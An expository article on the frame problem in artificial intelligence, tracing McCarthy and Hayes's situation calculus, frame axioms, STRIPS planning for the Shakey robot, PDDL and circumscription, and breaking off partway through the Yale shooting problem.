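# Reasoning about actions and change as a test of intelligence: the frame problem and the situation calculus

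## The telephone call of 1969: situation calculus and the frame problem

An action changes a few things and leaves nearly everything else as it was. Someone who paints a chair knows without thinking that the chair hasn't moved. The frame problem is how to represent, in a formal language, what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. It came out of artificial intelligence research in the 1960s, when some researchers hoped to build programs that would decide what to do by proving in logic that a plan would reach its goal. People have since used the problem to test formal theories of action and, more recently, AI systems such as language models. Philosophers extended the name to the wider relevance problem of how a mind finds what bears on its situation without examining everything it knows.

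The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They ran into it while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it will end up talking to the person at the other end. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, consistently argued that logical formalisation was the path to human-level AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he held that nobody could implement a kind of reasoning without a logical account of its subject matter. Many AI researchers see no need for such an account.

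### A chair in the situation calculus

The proof uses the situation calculus, which expresses facts about actions and change in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, describe it as the first formalism devoted to reasoning about actions. An example with a chair shows how it works. It is adapted from one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, in which somebody paints an object and then moves it outside.

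At the start the chair is red and stands in the house. Its colour and its place are fluents, properties of the world that can change over time. A fluent has a value only in a situation, which is the world as it stands after a given sequence of actions. If S0 names the starting situation, the two facts look like this:

`colour(Chair, Red, S0)`
`place(Chair, House, S0)`

Actions lead from one situation to another. The expression `do(a, s)` names the situation that someone reaches by doing action a in situation s. (The 1969 paper writes *result* where later authors write *do*, and gives the person who acts a separate place in the formula.) An effect axiom is a formula saying what an action changes, and under what conditions. Painting and moving need one each:

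`colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))`
`place(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))`

These formulas hold for every object x, colour c, place p and situation s. They mean that after someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a certain place, it is there. Neither formula has any conditions, which is unrealistic. An effect axiom in McCarthy and Hayes has three conditions. If a person has a key, the key fits a safe and the person is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when he opens it with the key.

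McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, but added that nobody would ever describe one completely, because people have only some of the facts about it. They wanted an "epistemologically adequate" representation, meaning one that a person or machine could use in practice to express the facts it actually has, such as that John is at home or that dogs chase cats. A description of the world as particles and forces might be true but useless for that purpose. Partial description leads to the frame problem, because if the formulas about a situation do not mention the chair's colour, they leave it open.

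### What follows from the axioms

Suppose somebody paints the chair blue, resulting in situation S1, and then moves it to the garden, resulting in situation S2. The axioms imply that the chair is blue in S1 and in the garden in S2, but they do not imply that it is still blue in S2, although anyone would expect it to be.

In classical logic, a conclusion follows from a set of premises when it is true in every possible world, or "model", in which all the premises are true. One counterexample is therefore enough to show that it does not follow. Suppose that in one world, moving an object turns it green. Every formula above is true in that world: the chair starts red and in the house, painting gives it the colour of the paint, and moving takes it to its new place. But the chair is green in S2, so the axioms do not imply that moving the chair leaves its colour unchanged.

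Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* illustrates the same gap with people. Alice is in a room, Bob is outside it, and Bob enters. An axiom about entering implies that Bob is now in the room, but not that Alice is still there. If a third person, Carol, was outside at the start, the axiom doesn't imply that she is still outside either, so facts about what is not the case must be carried forward just as facts about what is the case must be.

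The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, formulas saying that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The chair needs two:

`colour(x, c, s) → colour(x, c, do(move(x, p), s))`
`place(x, p, s) → place(x, p, do(paint(x, c), s))`

The proof now works. The chair is blue in S1, and moving a thing preserves its colour, so the chair is blue in S2. The world in which moving turns things green is no longer a counterexample, because the first frame axiom is false in it.

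A frame axiom causes trouble when it has an exception. Suppose that one of the places to which somebody can move the chair is a vat of yellow paint. A person who learns this withdraws the belief that the chair will end up blue. Classical logic cannot withdraw a conclusion in this way because it is monotonic, which means that if a set of formulas T implies B, then T together with any further formula A also implies B. B follows from T if it is true in every model of T, and a new premise can only rule out models, so B is still true in all those that remain. This suits mathematics, where a new theorem should not invalidate an old one. In the chair example, however, adding the formula about the vat produces the conclusion "yellow" while keeping the conclusion "blue". Given that a thing has only one colour, the axioms now contradict each other, and somebody has to rewrite the frame axiom.

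People seem to rely on a looser rule, the law of inertia, under which a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. This rule has no fixed list of exceptions, and a monotonic logic has no direct way to state such a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a mathematical proof, which must cover every contingency, with a plan for getting to the airport, which can reasonably ignore earthquakes and meteor strikes. Researchers later built nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can invalidate earlier conclusions, partly to capture the second kind of reasoning.

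### A definition of intelligence

Under McCarthy and Hayes's idea of intelligence, the missing conclusion about the chair is a serious failing, not just a nuisance for people who write axioms.

McCarthy and Hayes accepted Alan Turing's proposal that passing for a human in front of a sophisticated observer for half an hour would be sufficient for a machine to count as intelligent. But they thought it a distracting goal for research because it draws effort toward superficial features of human behaviour. They also considered it vague to define intelligence purely by behaviour, as the ability to solve problems that require intelligence in humans. They based their own definition on an internal model, writing that "an entity is intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world", provided that it is also clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information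 from outside when it needs to, and can perform the tasks that its goals demand and its physical abilities permit.

They acknowledged that introspection might mislead people into thinking that they use facts when they don't, and that some entities might meet every behavioural standard of intelligence without being organised this way. They still regarded a machine that manipulates facts as the "best bet", both for building intelligence and for understanding natural intelligence. The possibility of differently organised entities now looks more serious, because the products of machine learning typically bear no discernible relation to logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

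The definition comes with five sample questions that an intelligent entity should be able to ask itself and answer from its model, though not always correctly. One is "What will happen if I do a certain action?" The others are what will happen next in some aspect of the situation, what 3 + 3 is, what another person wants, and whether the entity can work out how to do something alone or must get information from elsewhere. McCarthy and Hayes did not think the list representative. But the question about the entity's own action is hard to omit, because on their account a reasoning program chooses what to do by working out what its possible actions would bring about.

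They then split intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part concerns which facts about the world a machine stores, and whether the answers to its problems follow logically from those facts. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the answers and chooses an action. They wrote that most AI research up to then had gone into the heuristic part, and that their paper was entirely about the epistemological part.

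To keep the two apart they imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me". An experimenter presents it with a proof step by step, and the program checks each step. Once the proof shows that it should do something, it does it. The program does not search for plans, or for proofs that plans work, so if nobody can prove to it that the chair in the garden will be blue, the facts in its memory must be too few. Even a program with unlimited speed and ingenuity would fail with the same facts, because there is no proof to find.

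This is why the frame problem could serve as a test of intelligence from the start. A machine that cannot predict what will be true after its own actions lacks an adequate model of the world in the definition's sense, however clever it may be. The test is also narrow, because the Missouri program will pass if its designer writes down enough facts. Passing does not show how a machine might acquire those facts for itself or find the useful ones in reasonable time.

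### The proof that stopped halfway

The telephone call appears in a discussion of a different topic, the knowledge a person needs to carry out a plan. McCarthy and Hayes had just considered a combination safe. Turning the dial to the combination opens the safe, but a person who doesn't know the combination can't follow that instruction. He can, however, turn the dial to what he thinks the combination is. The same is true of a telephone number, so a caller p who wants to talk to q should first look up q in the telephone book and then dial what p now believes q's number to be.

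They wrote down seven premises, which in plain words are these:

1. p has the telephone book in S0.
2. The book lists q in S0.
3. If, in any situation, a person has the book and the book lists someone, then after looking that someone up, the person has the right idea of the number.
4. If, in any situation, the person to be called is at home and the caller has a telephone, then after the caller dials the right number the two are in conversation.
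5. q is at home in S0.
6. The object named Telephone is a telephone.
7. p has Telephone in S0.

Premises 3 and 4 are the effect axioms. With shortened names and *do* in place of *result*, they read:

`has(p, Book, s) ∧ listed(q, Book, s) → idea(p, q, do(lookup(p, q), s)) = number(q)`

`at(q, home(q), s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ telephone(x) → talking(p, q, do(dial(p, number(q)), s))`

Let S1 be the situation after p has looked up q's number, `do(lookup(p, q), S0)`. The aim is to prove that if p dials his idea of q's number in S1, p and q will then be talking.

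Premises 1 and 2 meet the conditions of premise 3 in S0, so in S1 p's idea of the number equals q's number. One can therefore replace the other in any formula, and dialling the idea is the same action as dialling the number.

The next step is to apply premise 4 in S1, where p dials. It implies that dialling leads to a conversation if, in S1, q is at home, p has some object x, and x is a telephone. Premise 6 establishes the last condition. Premises 5 and 7 establish that q is at home and p has the telephone, but only in S0. All the premises establish about S1 is that p has the right idea of the number, so the proof cannot continue.

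No proof from the seven premises can show that the conversation takes place, because all seven can be true when it doesn't. They are true, for example, in a world where looking in the telephone book makes the caller's telephone vanish, and in one where q leaves the house whenever someone looks up the number.

If p had known the number by heart, the plan would have been just to dial in S0, and premises 4 to 7 would have been enough. The gap arises because p's facts describe the situation before another action, but p needs them after it. Any plan with more than one step can have this gap.

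Premise 6 still holds after the lookup only because it mentions no situation and therefore holds in all of them. This amounts to assuming that a telephone is always a telephone. The same is true of q's number. Leaving out the situation takes no extra work and is fine for facts that stay fixed through the whole story, but it doesn't help with where people are and what they are holding, because actions change these.

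To make the proof come out, McCarthy and Hayes replaced premise 3 by a longer one. With s′ for the situation after the lookup, it reads:

`at(q, y, s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ has(p, Book, s) ∧ listed(q, Book) → at(q, y, s′) ∧ has(p, x, s′) ∧ idea(p, q, s′) = number(q)`

The revised statement keeps its original content at the end and adds two frame conditions before it. If q was at place y before the lookup, q is still at y afterwards, and if p had object x before, p still has it. Substituting q's home for y and Telephone for x gives the missing facts about S1, that q is still at home and p still has the telephone. It follows that p and q will be in conversation.

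"This works", they wrote, but the extra hypotheses about what stays the same are "quite ad hoc". The formula specifies only the whereabouts of q and the possessions of p, because this proof needed those. It does not specify where p is after the lookup, or where anyone other than q is, and no formula covers what dialling leaves unchanged. If p wanted to ring a second friend after talking to q, the proof would stall again, because nothing would establish that the friend was still at home or that p still had a telephone.

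### How many frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes returned to the matter later in the paper, under the heading "The Frame Problem". They noted that a description covering m fluents and n actions may need as many as mn statements that a particular action does not change a particular fluent.

For the chair, n and m are both 2, which gives four pairs of an action and a fluent. Two are effects and two need frame axioms, a manageable number. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, still a very small part of what an adult knows about a household, there are 100,000 pairs. If each action changes five fluents, 500 pairs are effects and the other 99,500 need frame axioms. Adding one more fluent can then mean writing up to 100 new formulas, nearly all of them stating that an existing action does not change it.

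Fluents shorten the description of an action's effects, but frame axioms add back some of the length. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of ten light bulbs, each on or off, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations. A state-by-state description would need 1,024 entries for a single switch, although the switch affects only one bulb. With one fluent for each bulb, the effect of a switch is a short statement about its own bulb. But ten switches and ten bulbs make 100 pairs, and in 90 of them the switch does nothing to the bulb. Each of those 90 pairs needs its own frame axiom unless there is a more compact way to state what doesn't change.

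One reply is that researchers should just write the frame axioms, which are tedious rather than difficult, and which a program could generate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explicit frame axioms solve the purely logical problem in ordinary monotonic logic, and people have applied the technique successfully to quite complex cases. The number of axioms is therefore, by itself, a problem of economy that a researcher with patience and a large memory could tolerate. Raymond Reiter's successor state axioms later made this problem much less serious by using one formula for each fluent.

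The harder problem is that most frame axioms have exceptions. Someone who goes to the store with $20 in a pocketed wallet can assume that the money is still there on arrival, but can't make the same assumption about $20 left on the counter while shopping. An axiom stating that shopping leaves one's money where it was would need a condition for the counter, another for a hole in the pocket, and so on. Any of the 99,500 formulas might need this kind of revision, and in a monotonic logic each exception requires changing the formula itself.

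### Declaring a frame

McCarthy and Hayes thought they could find a solution in how programming languages behave. A designer declares that certain fluents belong to a "frame", then describes an action by stating which of them it changes and presumes the rest unchanged. The frame problem is named after this device.

Their model was the assignment statement of ALGOL, a programming language of the time. When a person p goes to a place y, one writes:

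`location(p) := y`

A programmer who reads this line knows that it gives one variable a new value and leaves the rest alone. Nobody writes that the other variables keep their values, because that is part of what assignment means. In the same way, a single convention about how to read action descriptions replaces the thousands of frame axioms.

The simple version assumes that p can go anywhere. To allow for failure, they wrote `tryfor(y, x)` on the right-hand side, where x is the place that p starts from. The expression equals y if p can get to y, and x if something bars the way. They also noted, but did not resolve, the difficulty that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on one another in others. A book's location is independent of its owner's until the owner picks up the book and walks off with it. A single assignment to `location(p)` then fails to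 record that the book has moved too. They suggested that ALGOL's way of grouping statements into blocks might help, but did not develop the idea.

### What could go wrong with a telephone call

The other way out came from a different weakness in the proof. Even the repaired premises say that a caller who looks up the number will know it, and that dialling it will produce a conversation. Neither is strictly true. McCarthy and Hayes gave seven examples of what might prevent it:

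- The page with q's number may be missing from the book.
- p may be blind.
- Someone may have inked out the number on purpose.
- The telephone company may have printed it wrongly.
- q may have got the telephone only recently.
- The telephone system may be out of order.
- Something may suddenly incapacitate q.

A condition can exclude any one of these difficulties, but anyone can extend the list indefinitely, so excluding each one separately is impractical.

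They proposed weakening the claim with an operator, *normally*. The axiom then says that if q is at home, normally they talk after p dials, instead of "if q is at home and p dials, they talk". Two more operators, *consistent* and *probably*, allow a conclusion to be drawn from this axiom. If Φ does not contradict anything in the record so far, one may add "consistent Φ". From "normally Φ" and "consistent Φ", one may infer "probably Φ". If Ψ follows from a set of sentences, then "probably Ψ" follows when those sentences are only probable.

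For the call, the reasoner concludes that p and q will probably talk, as long as nothing on record contradicts this. Suppose the record also includes the fact that the telephone system is broken in S0 (*kaput* in the paper's formula) and the rule that nobody has a conversation over a broken system. A conversation is then no longer consistent with the record, so the reasoner cannot draw the conclusion. Adding information has blocked an earlier inference, which cannot happen in monotonic logic.

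This could help with the frame problem because moving the chair would normally leave its colour unchanged, and a vat of yellow paint would be one more reason to withhold that conclusion. McCarthy and Hayes saw the connection but gave it a single sentence, saying that many of the problems behind frames "might be handled in a similar way". Sandewall (2006), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, points out that they gave no details. No program can check in general whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others, so McCarthy and Hayes suggested settling for what a particular proof procedure could show. They expected that a system would sometimes infer both "probably Φ" and "probably not Φ", and proposed that it should then search for a contradiction. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

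In Sandewall's view, the three operators have the merit of separating what a reasoner has established from what it has only presumed, a distinction that some simpler successors gave up. In the late 1980s, road-traffic experts in Prometheus, a European research project, reported that many accidents happen because a driver makes a plausible but wrong guess about a situation. To reason about such cases, a system must be able to represent both that something is normally true and that it is not true now.

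McCarthy and Hayes agreed that their formalism would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. They were unsure how to do this for sentences about "all" or "some" things in a way that matched people's degree of conviction. The information needed to set the numbers is also usually unavailable; nobody knows, for example, the probability that a given page is missing from a given telephone book.

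In their review of the philosophical literature they mentioned one more possibility, which they had not investigated in detail. A reasoner could assume that everything true before an action is still true after it, add the action's effects, and accept that the result will often be inconsistent, with the chair both red and blue. A theory by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher offered a rational way to restore consistency, and the fluents dropped would be the ones that the action had changed.

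### The frame problem and its neighbours

The seven obstacles to the call are instances of what researchers now call the qualification problem, which is how to state what an action requires when the list of things that could prevent it has no end. The frame problem proper is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. The ramification problem, which is closely related to both, is how to derive an action's indirect effects.

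The switch and bulb example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues also illustrates these problems. The frame problem concerns what flipping the switch leaves unchanged, such as the other nine bulbs. Flipping the switch also lights the room, so a person can read there, but it would be odd to include "makes reading possible" in the description of a switch. That conclusion should follow from a general law about lit rooms, and deriving it that way is the ramification problem. The qualification problem arises because the switch works only if many other conditions hold, for example that no war has destroyed the power line to the house. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues think this last problem is not specific to actions, since any representation leaves out part of the physical world, and the problem arises as soon as somebody chooses what to include.

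A solution to one of these problems can interfere with a solution to another. Suppose a cushion is on a chair and someone moves the chair to the garden. A frame axiom on which moving one object leaves all others where they were holds for the table and the lamp but fails for the cushion, which moves with the chair.

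## Shakey the robot: listing only what an action changes

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, used the idea that McCarthy and Hayes had sketched with ALGOL of describing an action by what it changes and presuming that everything else stays the same. It made plans for Shakey, an early mobile robot that moved around a few rooms and pushed boxes. Even a robot that does so little needs many facts about walls, doors and objects, and in *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) had in mind worlds with hundreds of stored formulas.

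They wanted to improve on a program by Cordell Green that planned by proof. To get a box to place b, Green's program tried to prove that there is a situation in which the box is at b, and the finished proof contained the actions leading there. Like the proof about the telephone call, this needed frame axioms. In an earlier technical note with the same title, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) give one for the robot's going from y to z. With *do* for the resulting situation, it reads:

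`object(u, s) ∧ at(u, x, s) → at(u, x, do(goto(y, z), s))`

The axiom that an object stays where it is when the robot moves is short, but the program may have to apply it again after every move it considers, for every object that matters to the plan. Nilsson and Fikes therefore stopped using logic to get from one state to the next. In STRIPS, a theorem prover answers questions about a single state, such as whether an action is possible, and a separate mechanism computes the next state.

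### A plan for three boxes

STRIPS describes an action by an operator, which has a precondition and two lists. The delete list names the formulas that may no longer be true after the action, and the add list names those that the action makes true. Two operators are enough to gather boxes (the names are slightly changed here):

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
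| `goto(m, n)` | `robotAt(m)` | `robotAt(m)` | `robotAt(n)` |
| `push(k, m, n)` | `robotAt(m)` and `at(k, m)` | `robotAt(m)`, `at(k, m)` | `robotAt(n)`, `at(k, n)` |

In the example that Fikes and Nilsson work through, the robot is at a, three boxes are at b, c and d, and the goal is to have all the boxes in one place. STRIPS found a plan of four steps. To apply an operator, it checks the precondition, strikes out what is on the delete list and writes in what is on the add list. The states are:

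| After | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | `robotAt(a)` | `at(Box1, b)` | `at(Box2, c)` | `at(Box3, d)` |
| `goto(a, c)` | `robotAt(c)` | `at(Box1, b)` | `at(Box2, c)` | `at(Box3, d)` |
| `push(Box2, c, b)` | `robotAt(b)` | `at(Box1, b)` | `at(Box2, b)` | `at(Box3, d)` |
| `goto(b, d)` | `robotAt(d)` | `at(Box1, b)` | `at(Box2, b)` | `at(Box3, d)` |
| `push(Box3, d, b)` | `robotAt(b)` | `at(Box1, b)` | `at(Box2, b)` | `at(Box3, b)` |

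Ten of the sixteen entries below the starting row are the same as the entry above them. A proof in Green's style would need a frame axiom for each of the ten, because the plan relies on all of them. For instance, Box 3 must still be at d when the robot comes to fetch it, and Box 1 must stay at b throughout. STRIPS does no reasoning about these unchanged entries. Green's program failed to solve this version of the problem, though it had solved a simpler version that took two actions.

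STRIPS finds the plan by working backward from the unmet parts of the goal. It first tries to prove that the goal is already true. This fails, but leaves an unfinished proof that could be completed if Box 2 and Box 3 were at b. STRIPS then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds `push(Box2, m, b)`. That operator's precondition, that the robot be where Box 2 is, becomes a new goal. This leads to `goto(m, c)`, which is possible immediately because the robot is at a.

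Fikes and Nilsson also reported three tasks in a larger world of four rooms and a corridor. The plans had four to six steps and took between 66 and 123 seconds to compute. In one task, the robot had to turn on a light switch too high to reach. STRIPS planned for it to push a box to the switch and climb onto it, but the plan needlessly had the robot climb onto the box and off again before pushing it. The real robot could not climb boxes or turn on switches.

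### The saving, and where it comes from

In the household with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, 100 operators replace the 99,500 frame axioms, and each operator lists about five changes. Adding a fluent doesn't lengthen the description of any action that leaves it unchanged.

The telephone call also becomes easy. An operator for looking up a number would have "p knows q's number" on its add list and nothing on its delete list. After the lookup, the database therefore still contains the facts that q is at home and that p has a telephone, so p can dial. It also still contains the fact that a second friend is at home, which the 1969 repair did not settle.

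This works because of a convention about a database. In the situation calculus, "the robot is at a in S0" remains true forever and can be kept alongside "the robot is at c in S1". The formulas in the 1971 program don't mention a situation, and `robotAt(a)` is removed from the database when it stops being true. Brachman and Levesque (2005) say in their course slides that STRIPS does not represent histories of the world.

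McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, made the point precise. He wrote `db(p, s)` for "proposition p is in the database that goes with situation s". If the precondition of action a is true in s, a single axiom then covers everything that STRIPS does:

`db(p, do(a, s)) ↔ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s)) ∨ added(p, a, s)`

A proposition is in the new database if and only if the action added it, or it was in the old database and the action did not delete it. If the action's precondition is false, the database stays the same. These rules can be stated in ordinary monotonic logic without frame axioms. The law of inertia holds exactly for a database because its designers made it change only when a program changes it. It need not hold exactly for the world, so the rules don't guarantee that the database still matches the world after an update.

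### When the database stays true

Vladimir Lifschitz answered that question in 1987 by giving conditions under which an operator is a sound description of a real action. He treated the action as a function that takes one state of the world to another. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) restate his conditions and prove the resulting theorem with a computer checking every step.

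The conditions concern atomic facts, meaning those with a single predicate and no "not", "or" or "all", such as `at(Box2, c)`. An operator is sound if, in every state that satisfies its precondition, the action is possible, every true atomic fact that is not on the delete list stays true, and everything on the add list is true afterwards. If the starting database is true and every operator is sound, then the database at the end of any plan is true of the state that the actions produce. The proof goes one action at a time, since each sound update of a true database gives another true database.

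Compound formulas need a further condition. Lifschitz allowed them in the database only if they are true in every state of the world. Two formulas about the boxes show why:

`at(u, x) ∧ x ≠ y → ¬at(u, y)`
`at(Box1, x) → ¬at(Box2, x)`

The first statement is that nothing is in two places at once. The second is that Box 1 and Box 2 are in different places. Both are true at the start of the plan, and someone might add either to give the robot more information. Adding the first does no harm. But when the robot pushes Box 2 to b, where Box 1 is, the second becomes false. It stays in the database because it is not on the delete list of `push`, so the database now contains a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem prover could prove that any goal had been reached.

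McCarthy, who credits Lifschitz with the observation, called this instability a defect of STRIPS and of every system that updates its facts without using deduction. In the situation calculus, adding a true formula is always safe. The second formula would be about S0 and would still be true of S0 after the push.

Fikes and Nilsson knew of a related problem. From the positions of two boxes, a program may derive that they are next to each other and store that conclusion. If the robot then pushes one of them away, the conclusion is out of date, though no operator lists it. Their remedy was to attach to each derived formula the basic facts it depends on, and to check that those facts were still in the database whenever the program used the formula. The 1970 note also had a blunter rule, which deleted every formula that mentioned a deleted fact, even at the risk of losing some true ones. That rule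 would delete the formula about the two boxes, but taken literally, it would also delete the law that nothing is in two places at once, which Nilsson and Fikes assumed to be part of every state.

Modern planners mostly avoid the trouble by storing only atomic facts and treating any atomic fact not in the database as false. This closed-world assumption makes the delete list riskier in one respect. In the original program, deleting a formula did not imply that it was false, so a delete list that was too long lost information but introduced no errors. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner treats a deleted fact as false, so deleting a fact that is still true introduces an error.

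### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Add and delete lists shorten the description of an action, which deals with the representational side of the frame problem. In 1987 the AI researcher Drew McDermott distinguished this from the computational side, which is how to compute the consequences of an action without going through everything the action leaves alone. A short description does not guarantee efficient computation, because a program could store the law of inertia in one line and still check each of 1,000 fluents for changes after every action.

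STRIPS keeps all formulas in one common store and records each state as two short lists of differences from the starting state, so it does not copy the unchanged facts. The state after `goto(a, c)` is the starting state with `robotAt(a)` removed and `robotAt(c)` added. STRIPS produces it without processing any facts about the boxes. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie, because the program changes only the parts of its record that stand for things that have changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most symbolic AI programs use some version of it.

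For people who build such programs, little of the problem seems to remain, because the operators are short and the updates are quick. Lormand (1998) reports in *Frame Problem* that when philosophers went on to ask how a mind can ignore what is irrelevant, McDermott and Patrick Hayes protested that this had no connection with the original frame problem.

They have a good case on the narrow problem. But the strategy saves work only in updating the state, not in reasoning about it. In the three tasks that Fikes and Nilsson timed, the theorem prover took between 73 and 85 per cent of the total time. The strategy also has drawbacks, mainly for the designer.

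The main difficulty is that somebody must foresee every effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the record still has it in the cupboard. By Lifschitz's standard the operator is unsound, because a fact that is not on its delete list has become false. The error may not matter while the robot is making tea, but it will if the robot's next job is to fetch the spoon. Even `goto` has an effect that is easy to miss, because it may leave the robot facing a different way. Fikes and Nilsson had to extend the notation so that `goto` could delete the old direction, whatever it was.

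Someone who adds a new fluent therefore doesn't have to write 100 frame axioms for it, but still has to go through the 100 actions and consider whether each one affects it. Fikes and Nilsson thought a truly intelligent system should always be able to solve problems slightly harder than those it had already solved, and they hoped STRIPS would learn new operators by joining old ones together. Even then, people would have had to supply the effects of the basic operators.

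The scheme also needs a designer who knows a great deal about the starting state. *How Represent Actions?*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, lists the usual assumptions that the agent knows everything, nothing else causes change, and every action has a definite outcome. If the robot knows only that Box 3 is at c or at d, a database of atomic facts can't record this. Lifschitz's condition also rules out storing "at c or at d" as a formula, since it may become false when somebody moves the box. STRIPS is fast partly because it gives up the partial descriptions that McCarthy and Hayes wanted.

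### From STRIPS to PDDL

Some effects of an action depend on circumstances. Carrying a briefcase to the office also moves whatever is inside it. A STRIPS operator has fixed lists, so moving the briefcase would need a separate operator for each possible set of contents: four for two objects and 1,024 for ten. The designer could instead change what the state records, so that an object in the briefcase has no location of its own, but then every other operator that mentions locations has to account for that.

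PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, has a notation for such cases. A committee with McDermott in the chair produced it for a planning competition in 1998, so that different programs could attempt the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the manual, took over the central convention from STRIPS: if the effects of an action do not mention a fact, it stays as it was. PDDL has no separate delete list and marks a deletion with "not". The operator for pushing a box becomes:

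```
(:action push
  :parameters (?k ?m ?n)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?m) (at ?k ?m))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?n) (at ?k ?n)
               (not (robot-at ?m)) (not (at ?k ?m))))
```

A "when" clause describes effects that depend on circumstances. With such a clause, moving the briefcase also moves every object already in it from the old place to the new one. In the manual's example, the briefcase is at home with a paycheck in it, and a dictionary is also at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. A planner can take out the paycheck, put in the dictionary and move the briefcase. The paycheck stays at home because it is no longer in the briefcase, so the condition after "when" is false for it. The designer still has to think of the contents, but one clause covers any number of them.

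Not every program can handle this, so a PDDL file begins by declaring which features it uses. According to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS part of the language or a little more. For the 2002 competition, Maria Fox and Derek Long extended PDDL with numbers and actions that take time. ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, a page from a later competition, describes PDDL as the standard language for planning domains. Researchers have since used PDDL to write test worlds for language models.

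## The Yale shooting problem: why assuming no change is not enough

STRIPS follows the law of inertia without stating it, because its database keeps each fact until an action deletes it. Researchers who kept to logic wanted to state the law in a form that would also work when a reasoner has only some of the facts. By the early 1980s they had several nonmonotonic logics, and it seemed that one general axiom that allowed exceptions could replace all the frame axioms. In 1985 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tried this on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a person, and found that the logics did not determine whether that person died.

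### Circumscription

McCarthy proposed an axiom that marks exceptions with a predicate `Ab`, for "abnormal":

`holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))`

Here `holds(f, s)` means that fluent f is true in situation s. With this notation, a single axiom can cover every fluent. A fluent that is true before an action remains true afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. If we learn about the vat of yellow paint, we can add a formula making the chair's colour abnormal with respect to a move into the vat, without changing the axiom.

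On its own, the axiom implies very little, because in classical logic anything might be abnormal. Listing every harmless combination as "not abnormal" would just restate the 99,500 frame axioms. McCarthy instead proposed circumscription, which assumes that nothing is abnormal except what the axioms force to be abnormal.

To make this exact, call the set of things of which `Ab` is true in a model the model's exceptions. A model of the axioms is minimal if no other model with the same objects has a smaller set of exceptions, where "smaller" means that the set lacks at least one of the first model's exceptions and contains no new ones. The conclusions of circumscription are the formulas that are true in every minimal model. In its basic form, McCarthy's method adds one formula to the axioms A:

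`∀P ((A(P) ∧ P ⊆ Ab) → P = Ab)`

A(P) stands for the axioms with P in place of `Ab`. The formula means that no predicate satisfies the axioms while being true of fewer things than `Ab`. For reasoning about actions, `holds` must be free to vary along with `Ab`, because changing the set of exceptions usually changes which fluents are true.

Suppose a chair and a lamp were in the house before the removal men came. An axiom says that whatever was in the house before the visit is still there afterwards unless it is abnormal. The chair is known to be gone, so it must be abnormal, while the lamp may or may not be. The possible sets of abnormal objects are therefore {Chair} and {Chair, Lamp}. Only the first is minimal, so circumscription implies that the lamp is still in the house. If somebody then discovers that the lamp is gone too, {Chair, Lamp} becomes the smallest possible set and the earlier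 conclusion no longer follows.

Suppose we know only that the chair and the lamp are not both still there. {Chair} and {Lamp} are both minimal, because neither set contains the other. Circumscription correctly implies that one of them has gone, without settling which. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) give a similar case about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so the rules don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott do not count this against the logics, since it is hard to see what else could follow.

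### Load, wait, shoot

Their own story should have only one ending. A person, whom later authors call Fred, is alive in S0. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots Fred with it. With "not alive" in place of their separate fluent for being dead, the axioms are:

1. `holds(alive, S0)`
2. `holds(loaded, do(load, s))`
3. `holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬holds(alive, do(shoot, s))`
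4. `holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))`

Axiom 3 covers both the effect of a shot from a loaded gun and the exception that goes with it. No axiom makes waiting abnormal for anything. The table gives two models of the axioms:

| | S0 | S1, after `load` | S2, after `wait` | S3, after `shoot` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model: loaded | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected model: alive | yes | yes | yes | no |
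| Rival model: loaded | no | yes | no | no |
| Rival model: alive | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the expected model, the gun is still loaded after the shot, but only because there is no axiom that shooting empties it. The gun becomes unloaded during the wait in the rival model, for no reason, and Fred survives.

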